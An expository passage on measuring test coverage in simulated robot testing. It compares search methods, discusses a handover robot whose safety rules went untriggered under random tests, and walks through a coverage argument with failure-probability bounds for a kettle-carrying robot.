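| Random | 4 × 4,603 | 52% | 3.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Genetic search | 4 × 4,603 | 12% | 89% | 7 of 7 |

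(For the last two methods, the coverage is the average over four series.)

The method with full coverage missed four of the seven patterns that the method with the lowest coverage found. The uniformity hypothesis was evidently false here, because different starting positions within one cell led to different failures. However, the comparison favors the two methods without full coverage, which had 3.6 times as many runs in total, and some patterns occurred only once in 18,412 runs. The genetic search also started with information from earlier tests about where failures were likely.

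The experiment's second robot, an ordinary seven-jointed arm, had 68,334 feasible cells. Testing each cell once gave a failure rate of 16.5%. A similar number of random tests covered only 64% of the cells but gave nearly the same failure rate, 17.2%.

A needle in a fixed entry point is a convenient case because three numbers describe it. A kitchen task with several loose objects needs many more, and there is no known short formula for the feasible positions of a dishcloth. Jiang and colleagues add that for VLAs, testers would also have to cover the appearance of the scene, the wording of the instruction and what has happened so far.

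### Rules that never applied

The best reason to measure coverage is that a robot may show no failures only because the relevant test never took place. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) tested a humanoid robot that hands an object to a person. The robot checks the person's gaze, their hand position and whether they are pulling on the object, and it should let go only if all three are right. The software monitored 11 safety and functional rules and recorded how often each applied.

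In 100 tests with random human actions, two of the 11 rules never applied. One required the robot to release the object when the person was ready. The other limited the speed of the robot's hand in a collision with the person. Another 100 tests, in which the person always activated the robot, didn't trigger them either. The researchers then generated four tests from a formal model of the handover, which together triggered all 11 rules. In one of them, the robot hit the person faster than the permitted 250 mm/s.

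The random tests had already shown that the arm often moved too fast, but not that it could hit someone while doing so. Without the count of triggers, 200 tests with no violation of the collision rule could have been mistaken for evidence that the robot obeyed it. Random search missed these situations because a handover requires several steps in the right order, which random actions rarely produce. In the welding cell, an unlucky starting position was enough to create such a situation.

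Araiza-Illan and colleagues also listed 33 combinations of human behavior and robot response. Thirteen, such as releasing the object while the person looks away, should be impossible if the software is correct. Another 100 random tests reached 7 of the other 20, so coverage was 35%, or 21% with the impossible combinations included. The 13 don't belong in the coverage figure, but the monitor should still check for them, because a run that reached one would expose a fault.

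Alexander and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid the question of coverage, because anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is claiming that it covers enough situations. A list lets others check that claim. This is a persuasive argument for publishing the list along with the percentage.

### A coverage argument for carrying a kettle

Suppose a developer wants to use coverage to show that a robot can safely carry a full kettle to the table. The tester keeps the four other factors from the pairwise example (handle, light, child and request) and simulates all 16 combinations 20 times each. None of the 320 runs ends in a spill. The argument from these runs to a safe robot has several steps, and each can fail:

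| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The four factors include everything that matters | A loose lid causes spills, and the lid is not on the list |
| The robot behaves alike within each combination | It avoids a child in front of it but not one behind it |
| Each run entered the intended situation | The child arrives after the robot has put the kettle down |
| The monitor detects every spill | The simulator has no water, so the monitor notices only a dropped kettle |
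| Simulated results hold in real kitchens | Real wet handles are more slippery |
| No spills in 320 runs means that spills are rare in use | The home's usual conditions differ from the mix in the tests |

The developer can check some of these steps. Logs show whether the child was close while the robot held the kettle. Alexander and colleagues suggest testing the list by planting faults in the robot's software and counting how many the tests reveal. If the tests miss a planted fault that makes the robot ignore people behind it, the tester needs to divide "child nearby" into more cases.

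The last step also needs exposure data. Jiang and colleagues chose a budget of 4,603 runs so that, if every random test passed, they could be 99% confident that the failure probability was below 0.1%. This result applies only to starting positions drawn in the same way.

For the kettle, 320 runs without a spill give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9% on the failure probability if all 16 combinations are equally common in use. A family with a toddler and a dim kitchen might nearly always ask for the kettle under just one of these combinations. Only 20 runs tested that combination, so the bound for this family is about 14%, even though coverage of the list is 100%.
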